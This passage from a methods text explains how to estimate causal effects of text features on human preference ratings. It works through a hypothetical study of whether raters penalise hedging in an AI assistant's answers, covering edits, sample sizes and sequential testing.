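Separability is more plausible for hedging than for length. It's easy to imagine the same answer with and without "probably", but harder to imagine it becoming much longer with no change in information, clarity or repetition. Imai and Nakamura suggest checking the assumption by editing only the target feature, collecting new ratings and seeing whether the estimate stays about the same. This check is itself a controlled perturbation, so it needs edits without important side effects.

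These methods all start with a feature the researcher has chosen. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, instead search for the feature with the largest effect. In their running example, an instructor wants to know what kind of course description attracts students. The method scores every existing description on a candidate feature, such as formality. It then estimates how enrolment would change if high-scoring descriptions became more common, adjusting for recorded facts such as the subject and the instructor. The search covers only features that are neither too rare nor too common to compare.

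The method reweights existing texts, so it avoids the side effects of editing. But if formal descriptions also tend to be vague, giving them more weight makes vague descriptions more common too. The estimate is then closer to the natural effect of formality than to its isolated effect. For preference labels, the method looks most useful for suggesting features that an experiment could test.

### A study plan: do our raters punish hedging?

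Suppose a developer notices that its assistant sounds more certain after each round of training, and suspects that raters are punishing hedges. That suspicion covers several questions, which call for different methods:

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Do hedged answers lose more often? | Compare win rates in natural comparisons |
| Do they lose to answers that are otherwise similar? | Feature regression |
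| Would removing the hedges win votes? | Edit a random sample of hedged answers |
| Would adding a hedge lose votes? | Edit a random sample of unhedged answers |
| Does the penalty depend on correctness? | Randomise hedging separately in correct and wrong answers |
| Would a reward model learn the penalty? | Train one on the labels and score edited answers |

The developer defines a hedge as any phrase that makes a claim less certain, such as "probably" or "I think". Refusals and advice to see a professional don't count, because raters may dislike them for other reasons.

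To screen existing labels, the developer has a language model mark the hedges in 20,000 recent comparisons. Experts check a random subsample so that the developer can correct for annotation errors. In 3,000 of the pairs, only one answer hedges, and that answer wins 42% of the time. A regression that controls for length, refusals, correctness and the model that wrote each answer implies a win rate of 46%. Hedged answers usually contain one or two hedges and are correct 60% of the time.

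The developer draws two random samples of starting answers. One has hedged answers, half of them correct and half wrong, and the other has unhedged answers, with correct and wrong ones in their natural proportions. Every answer keeps its original prompt and competing answer.

Editors remove all the hedges from the hedged answers and add one or two, in varied wording, to the unhedged ones. If a language model does the editing, it rewrites each answer twice. People who don't know the study's purpose then list every difference they can find between the versions. If an edit fails, the developer drops both versions of the answer before collecting any labels.

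The usual raters label the answers among their ordinary tasks, with the usual instructions. Each rater sees only one version of an answer, chosen at random. Detecting a five-point difference between two evenly matched groups takes about 1,560 judgments per group. Two versions of each answer and two kinds of starting answer make four groups, or about 6,240 judgments. Adding 20% to allow for repeated judgments by the same raters brings the total to about 7,500.

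The developer may want to stop collecting data early if the answer becomes clear, but repeatedly checking ordinary significance tests makes false alarms much more likely. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, provide intervals that remain valid however often researchers look at the data. In the conjoint settings they tested, stopping early often reduced the sample by more than a quarter on average. The developer could decide in advance to stop once the interval is narrow enough, whether or not it includes zero, so that a finding of little or no effect would also be informative.

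The two samples should be analysed separately. Suppose that, in the full-size study, removing hedges raises the win rate by eight points for correct answers and two points for wrong ones. If 60% of naturally hedged answers are correct, the average gain is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 9. In the same example, adding a hedge to unhedged answers lowers the win rate by three points, with an interval from a loss of 6.5 to a gain of 0.5.

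The raters penalize hedging in answers that already hedge, but the evidence for unhedged answers is inconclusive. The regression implied a penalty of about four points, which is compatible with the experiment. The developer could reasonably use the regression to monitor hedging in later data and repeat the experiment when the assistant or the raters change.

The gap between correct and wrong answers is smaller than its margin of error of about seven points, but it matters for what the developer does next. Raters may be right to mark down a correct answer for a needless hedge, but if they also mark down warranted hedges in wrong answers, training on their labels could teach the assistant to be overconfident. The developer would need a larger sample of wrong answers to find out whether raters do this.

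A useful statement of the result would be "Removing all hedges from our hedged answers raised their win rate against their original rivals by 5.6 points." The developer should publish it with the definition of a hedge, examples of the edits, the number of edits that failed, the share of correct answers and the instructions that raters saw.
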